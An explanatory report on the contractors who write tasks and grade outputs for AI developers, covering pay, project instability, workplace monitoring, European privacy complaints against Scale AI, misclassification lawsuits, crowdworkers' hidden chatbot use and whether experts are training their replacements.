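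Mao and colleagues wrote the accusations in advance, so the experiment does not measure how often real colleagues make such mistakes. Because every accusation was false, an agent that ignored all criticism would have scored perfectly on avoiding damage. The researchers suggest adding justified complaints to test whether agents can protect correct work and still fix real faults.

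## Pay, conditions and legal disputes, 2022 to 2026

Most of the people who write tasks and grade outputs are contractors hired by data vendors, which sell the work to AI developers. A report on workers in Kenya first drew much public attention to this arrangement.

### From Kenyan labellers to American lawyers

In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in Time magazine that the outsourcing firm Sama had employed Kenyans to label descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech for OpenAI. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover supervisors and other costs. Workers told Perrigo that they read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift and that the material had scarred them. Sama said the number was 70. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early.

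OpenAI used these labels to train a toxic-text filter, not a reward model. It also used intermediaries to recruit the contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers at about the same time.

Vendors began to recruit by profession when developers wanted rubrics as well as rankings. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 trainers for *You Could Be Next*, a March 2026 feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. Vendors advertised for chefs, police sergeants, wildlife-conservation scientists and experts in the humour of young North American teenagers.

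The workforce is now large. Mercor, a vendor founded in 2023, says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, has more than 900,000 freelance workers, according to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, a statement by the Austrian privacy group noyb. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that experts make up 30 per cent of participants on Prolific, a British platform, and that "data annotator" ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing US jobs.

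### From developer to contractor

People in the industry described to Dzieza how an order usually proceeds:

1. A developer finds that its model is weak at, say, chemistry and orders training data from a vendor.
2. The vendor estimates the cost and recruits chemists.
3. The chemists complete a batch of tasks. The project then pauses while the developer tests how the data affect its model.
4. The developer asks for slightly different data. If the new tasks take longer than the vendor estimated, the vendor cuts pay or tells people to work faster.
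5. The developer orders another batch, moves to another vendor or stops.

A vendor therefore needs many chemists at short notice and may need none a week later. Contractors bear most of this risk, because a vendor doesn't have to pay them between batches. A senior employee of a large vendor told Dzieza that developers also tell vendors little, so a purchase can fall through after the vendor has trained a thousand people.

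The chain can include other companies. One of Dzieza's interviewees found Mercor through a job advertisement by another company, Crossing Hurdles. Scale AI has used a contracting firm called HireArt.

Vendors also divide the work. One person writes a prompt and a rubric, and another checks the rubric. Others use it to grade a model's answers, write the ideal answer, or set out every step towards that answer as if they were a chatbot thinking aloud. For some projects, Mercor assigns lawyers or consultants to imaginary companies, where they produce a hundred or more documents. A second team uses these documents to write tasks that the model fails. Project code names hide the customer's identity, so a person who writes a rubric may not know which model it will train or who will apply it.

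In *I Work in Hollywood*, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes grading a chatbot's replies to personal questions from people who wanted to know whether their feelings were justified or whether they were lovable. Fowler scored each reply from 1 to 5 and explained the score in writing. The project manager was a 22-year-old who had recently left university.

### A survey of 160 American workers

Research on data workers has focused on poorer countries. To study conditions in the United States, the Alphabet Workers Union and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 workers and interviewed 15 in depth. The Communications Workers of America, which the union belongs to, published the results.

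Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* gives a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, which would come to $22,620 a year. The other main results on pay and conditions were:

| Survey result | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Worry about meeting their financial responsibilities | 86% |
| Rely on public assistance, mainly for food and health care | 25% |
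| Have health insurance from their employer | 23% |
| Wait at least three hours a week for tasks to appear | 66% |
| Wait more than eight hours a week | 26% |
| Receive pay for time without tasks | 30% |
| Regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate training | 87% |

Unpaid waiting lowers the effective hourly wage. A person who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight hours without pay averages $11.76 an hour. Many respondents also have an estimated time for each task, and more than half of this group said it is often too short to complete the task accurately.

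There is no public list of data workers from which to draw a random sample. The respondents were people whom a union and a campaign group could reach and who chose to answer, and people with grievances have more reason to be in touch with such groups and to respond. The Alphabet Workers Union organises workers at Google's parent company and its suppliers, so people who rate Google's search results may be over-represented. Even a random sample of 160 could be wrong by about 8 percentage points on a question that splits people evenly, and self-selection adds an error that nobody can calculate.

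The survey is therefore good evidence that low pay, unpaid waiting and poor training exist in the American part of the industry, but not that 87 per cent of all data workers lack training. It also provides little information about lawyers and doctors who write rubrics for much higher pay. Nearly a quarter of respondents had insurance from an employer. Freelancers on a platform such as Outlier would not normally get this, so the sample must include employees of contracting firms.

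The same report found that workers value the flexibility and accessibility of the work. This finding is less likely to result from how respondents were chosen, since neither organisation had a reason to look for satisfied workers.

### What the advertised rates are worth

Pay for human trainers varies more than twentyfold:

| Work | Rate per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
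| Experts in condensed matter physics | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Software engineers | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Copywriters | from $45 | Dzieza |
| People tagging Instagram videos | $21, later $16 | Dzieza |
| Survey respondents (median) | $15 | Communications Workers of America |

The first four rows are advertised rates, which do not show how many hours of work people get. The top rate applies to specialists such as civil rights attorneys.

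According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages roughly $133 each per day, or $930 over a seven-day week, which equals just over nine hours of work at $100 an hour or about 44 hours at $21. Individual earnings vary widely. A passage from Dzieza's feature, reprinted by Longreads, mentions a playwright who earned $10,000 a month.

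Rates also change during a project. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said the work became more demanding while the time allowed and the pay went down. In November 2025 the company ended the Instagram project, which had employed about 5,000 people at $21 an hour, and invited them to do the same work in a new project for $16. AI Productivity, a technology site, reports that Mercor promised steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours. A contractor would need to work 31 per cent more hours to earn as much as before. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively hire in those states, but people there who were already on the project could continue if they wished.

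Many people still find the pay better than their alternatives. One person with an Ivy League doctorate, described in Futurism, was living on food stamps and applied for a Mercor job at $55 an hour, far more than they had earned as a cashier and substitute teacher. Others take the work because they can't find any in their own field. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a journalist who labelled data on commission for the vendor Invisible Technologies to pay the bills, and found competing for assignments exhausting.

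### Projects that stop without warning

Katya, a former journalist who spoke to Dzieza under a pseudonym, enjoyed writing prompts and rubrics for Mercor and said it felt like a real job. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. On her next project, managers gave half an hour's notice of new tasks, and hundreds of people rushed to finish as many as they could before the supply ran out.

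In a passage reprinted by Longreads, the screenwriter Fowler similarly recalls being "hired and fired on seven different projects over four different platforms" between February and April 2026. Documents and chat channels disappeared. Contractors on Surge AI's platform often discover that they have lost their work when they log in and find no tasks.

Mercor told Fowler that it tries to give people as much notice as possible when projects change. Its spokesperson told Dzieza that the work is contract work, which can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job.

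That reply is fair to only some contractors. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes both people who do this work in the evenings alongside full-time jobs and people who have lost their jobs. Both groups are free to choose their hours, but someone with a salary can ignore a 7 p.m. message that new tasks have arrived, while someone who depends on the tasks for rent has to be available at any time. One screenwriter with a child told Dzieza about trying to fit in as many hours as possible before bed whenever tasks appeared.

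### Secrecy and monitoring

Contractors are usually not allowed to name the customer or describe the work in detail. One Mercor agreement lets them say only that they provided expertise in their field to improve models for a leading AI laboratory. Developers have reason to want this secrecy, since a list of tasks would show competitors where a model is weak. Secrecy also makes it hard for contractors to prove their experience to another vendor, compare rates or organise. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry for about a decade, told Dzieza that it gives the laboratories power over prices.

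Vendors also monitor contractors while they work. Mercor has used the program Insightful, which records contractors' computer activity to the second and prompts them to confirm they are working if they stop typing for a few minutes. The company can deduct time that the program classifies as unproductive. One contractor, afraid of losing the job, switched the program off while reading instructions and whenever a task went over its target time, and so was not paid for that work.

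If contractors hide the extra time they need, the vendor's records also become inaccurate. A five-hour task appears to take three and a half hours, so the vendor has no reason to raise the target.

Scale has its own screen-monitoring tool for some Outlier projects. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises the company's notice of 19 August 2026. The tool takes a screenshot about once a minute and can also record video. The screenshots may include private messages or other people's information. Scale deletes ordinary screenshots after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. It says the tool does not use the webcam or microphone. Automatic checks of the screenshots can lead Scale to suspend an account or withhold payment, in severe cases because of a single screenshot.

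### The European privacy complaints

On 27 October 2026 noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, each concerning one Outlier worker. Two went to the regulator in Austria and one each to the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. According to *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026), a company with a main office in the EU deals with one lead regulator, but Scale has no such office, so each complaint went to the regulator in the worker's home country.

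The complaints make these allegations:

- Outlier's website sent information about workers to outside companies, including TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, through trackers of the type that advertisers use.
- Workers had to prove their identity repeatedly to a company called Persona with identity documents and video of their faces.
- Scale did not answer workers who asked for copies of their own data.

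The filings mention up to 19 trackers. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that the French complaint accuses one of them, Fullstory, of logging keyboard input and cursor movements. Researchers who examined the trackers said such records could be used to replay a work session.

Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said that it discloses its practices, that they require consent, and that it does not sell contributors' personal data. It said that monitoring prevents fraud, protects customers' secrets and ensures correct payment, and that contributors switch on the screen-recording tool themselves.

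Consent is likely to be a central issue. The GDPR requires it to be freely given, and a worker who loses paid work by refusing has little freedom to refuse. In its notice about screen monitoring, Scale cites a "legitimate interest" instead of consent, which the law permits if the company's need outweighs the effect on the person. Popular AI points out that contributors who refuse can stay on Outlier but cannot do paid work on projects that require the tool.

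Scale's case seems stronger for identity checks than for advertising trackers. A vendor that sells human expertise has a good reason to check who is doing the work, but it is harder to see why preventing fraud would require sending details of a work session to an advertising network. The regulators have not yet established what the trackers sent, though Scale's privacy policy says it shares personal information with such networks for marketing.

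noyb asked the regulators to investigate and consider fines. By 3 November none had found that Scale broke the law, and noyb's announcement gave no date for a decision.

### Employees or independent contractors

The American lawsuits mostly concern employment status. Vendors classify almost all their trainers as independent contractors. Contractors have no general right to a minimum wage, overtime pay, breaks or unemployment benefits, and vendors do not pay payroll taxes for them.

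California law makes it difficult to classify trainers as independent contractors. It presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show that the worker is free from the company's control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade in the same kind of work. Detailed instructions, target times and monitoring software suggest control. A company that sells training data would also struggle to argue that producing the data is outside its usual business, although it could claim to be only a marketplace connecting experts with customers. Vendors can point out that contractors choose their hours and may work for competitors.

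The best-known case is *McKinney v. Scale AI*. New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) describes the complaint by Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker. The complaint alleges that Scale recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour and then used an algorithm to reduce or refuse payments. The law firm King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* reports that Scale agreed to settle the class action for $12.5 million. Such a settlement needs a judge's approval and does not decide whether the workers were employees.

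A second California complaint against Scale came from Chloe Agape, a former worker in New York who started as a contractor and later held a salaried job. Gazetteer SF reports that Agape sued Scale and HireArt for wage theft in May 2025, on the same day the US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale.

A lawsuit filed in a Texas federal court on 8 May 2026, *White v. Mercor.io Corporation*, accuses Mercor of misclassifying more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). Dzieza had already counted three class actions against Mercor in the six months before March, as well as an earlier one against Surge AI.

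In June, Mercor asked the Texas judge to send the case to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). An arbitrator is a private decision-maker, and arbitration agreements often require each worker to bring a claim alone. Few contractors would hire a lawyer to recover $2,000, for example, but 30,000 such claims together would be worth $60 million. The outcome of Mercor's request could therefore matter as much as the question of employment status.

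Contractors have also sued Mercor over their personal data. Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal in April that at least seven class actions had followed a data breach at another company. Identity checks and monitoring put contractors at risk however the vendor uses the information, because they increase the amount of data that can be stolen.

Even if workers win in California, the effect may be limited. Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing Mercor and other platforms, compares the contractors to Uber drivers but points out that drivers have to be in the city where they work. A vendor can move most online tasks to a place with lower wages and fewer rules. Tasks that require, for example, a lawyer qualified in California would be harder to move.

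### Rushed work and answers from chatbots

The union argues in its report that poor conditions also make AI systems worse. This is plausible, because a grader without enough time will tend to judge what is quick to see, such as length and tone, and a rubric writer without training may leave out the criterion that matters. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study worked quickly and missed most factual errors. But the union's survey measured workers' opinions, not the quality of their work, and no study described here has compared the same task under good and bad conditions.

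There is better evidence of another risk, that workers paid to write their own answers use a chatbot instead. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to shorten abstracts of medical papers. Using a program that detects machine-written text and records of typing and pasting, they estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model.

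In a follow-up the same year, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30 per cent of workers used a language model for a similar task when given no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut that figure by about half. Summaries by workers who were asked not to use a model contained fewer of the important keywords, so the request did not improve their quality. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that about a third of participants recruited through Prolific admitted to using a language model to help answer open questions.

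These studies involved general online workers doing short, low-paid tasks. Better-paid professionals have more to lose if a vendor catches them using a chatbot, but it also saves them more time because their tasks take longer. Dzieza describes a retail expert whose job was to write requests that a model would fail. After the target time fell from eight hours to three and a half, the expert turned off the monitoring software, asked two chatbots how to write a request they could not answer, and used another to make the result sound more human.

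When a contractor uses AI without the developer's knowledge, the developer pays for independent human judgement but gets a model's instead. If the contractor lets a chatbot choose the better of two answers, the reward model learns the chatbot's preferences. If the chatbot writes the rubric, it may leave out the specific facts the developer hired an expert to provide. Vendors usually explain their ban on AI by saying that models get worse when they train on other models' output, but this is too simple, because developers deliberately use a great deal of model-written material, including prompts and rubrics.

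Contractors who use the same chatbot will agree with each other more often, and a vendor that measures quality by agreement may conclude that the data have improved.

Vendors therefore have reason to check for AI use, but the checks can harm honest people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 contractors use a chatbot, and an automatic check catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It flags 90 cheats and 45 honest workers. If everyone flagged loses pay, a third of them did nothing wrong. Having a person review each case before withholding pay would reduce these mistakes. Setting target times that people can meet would remove some of the temptation to use a chatbot.

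### Are professionals training their replacements?

Many contractors believe their work will lead to people losing their jobs. In the union's survey, 52 per cent thought they were training AI to replace other workers and 36 per cent thought they were training it to replace themselves. Katie Williams, a video editor who captioned and rated clips for Mercor, told the Wall Street Journal, "I joked with my friends I'm training AI to take my job someday," as quoted by Futurism.

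The argument is that training on experts' tasks and rubrics makes models better at the experts' work, and that employers then use the models instead of people. Trials of training on professional tasks give good support to the first claim, and contractors have noticed the improvement too. A linguist who had submitted three or four rubrics a week told Dzieza that by late 2025 it was hard to produce even one, because the models could answer almost everything. The project ended, and five months later the linguist had not found another.

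Evidence for the second step is mostly individual cases. A writer for an unscripted television show lost the job of drafting episodes and later found out that the producers were using ChatGPT for it. An online tutor lost work to a chatbot, and an illustrator lost 85 per cent of her paid work and blamed image generators. All three then took jobs training AI. Dzieza sought out AI trainers, so these cases cannot show how common such losses are. The losses also happened before these people became trainers. General-purpose models had already learned enough from published text and pictures to take over some of their work, whether or not anyone in their profession wrote a rubric.

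Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, uses the same hiring boom to argue the opposite, reasoning that if developers have to pay experts $100 an hour to explain professional work, that work must involve knowledge the models lack. Malone quotes Mary L. Gray, co-author of the book *Ghost Work*, who says that technology researchers have no training in the social interactions that motivate people. A job also contains many tasks, and a model that drafts a good contract does not also meet the client or take responsibility for the advice. But a need for experts today is weak evidence about the future, because developers hire them to narrow the gaps in the models' knowledge.

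The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who studies automation, gave Dzieza a third view. Weavers before the industrial revolution were self-employed and controlled their own time. After machines were introduced, many stayed in the industry but had to take factory jobs with longer hours, lower pay and close supervision. On this view, professionals may keep working but lose their independence, as some contractors already have.

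A professional who refuses the work does little to protect their profession. If one lawyer in a thousand declines to write rubrics, that lawyer loses the fee, the vendor hires another, and the model improves anyway. Acemoglu therefore suggests union-like organisations that would bargain collectively over data, so that companies could not make professionals compete against each other. Vendors' confidentiality rules and ability to recruit abroad would make such organisations hard to build.
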